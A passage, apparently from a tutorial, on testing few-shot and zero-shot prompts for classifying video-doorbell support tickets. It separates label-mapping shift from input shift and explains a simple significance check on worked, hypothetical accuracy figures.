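Setup covers problems the customer can fix in the app, including wifi passwords and pairing the chime. Fault means the doorbell or chime still fails after correct setup. Billing covers charges, invoices and subscriptions. Returns covers refunds and exchanges.

The tickets are about a video doorbell. Most are short messages typed on a phone, and many describe what the camera or chime is doing.

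Ticket: It won't connect to the wifi.
Category:
```

The definitions address the mapping shift, and the last paragraph before the ticket addresses the input shift. The company can delete either part and rerun the test to see which one matters.

Prompts 3 to 6 use the category names alone, so that a written rule can't hide the effect of the labels. Prompts 4 and 6 follow the same rule and differ only in the kind of ticket, so the gap between their results measures how much the input shift hurts performance. Comparing prompts 5 and 6, which contain the same tickets with different labels, measures the effect of the mapping shift. Prompt 3 has both shifts, and the company could use it today without new work.

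Suppose prompts 1 to 6 score 74, 83, 70, 80, 73 and 84%. The old router examples do worse than no examples. Relabelling them adds 10 points, and replacing them with doorbell tickets labelled under the right rule adds only 4 more. Most of the loss therefore comes from the mapping shift, which a better similarity search over the old labels would not fix. Prompt 2 needs no demonstrations and scores within a point of the best result, so the company would probably choose it and spend its labelling budget on a larger test set.

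If prompts 3 and 4 had instead both scored 70% and prompts 5 and 6 had both scored 84%, the labels would be fine and the router tickets would be the problem. The company should then collect doorbell tickets or mix a few into the router examples.

Each set of 16 tickets must include some on which the teams disagree, because otherwise relabelling changes nothing and the test can't detect a mapping shift. The company should also test each few-shot prompt with several sets of 16, since a single set can be unusually good or bad.

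Counting the tickets on which two prompts differ helps show whether a gap in accuracy is real. If prompt 4 is right and prompt 3 wrong on 20 of the 200 tickets, and the reverse happens on 8, the gap is 6 points. If the prompts were equally good, each of those 28 tickets would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 4% of the time. A split of 16 to 12, which is a gap of 2 points, could easily happen by chance.

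The answer holds only for the model tested. OpenAI advises developers to keep an application on a fixed model version and to rerun their tests when they change versions. Here that means rerunning all six prompts, because a model that follows demonstrations more readily could do better with prompt 6 and worse with prompt 3.
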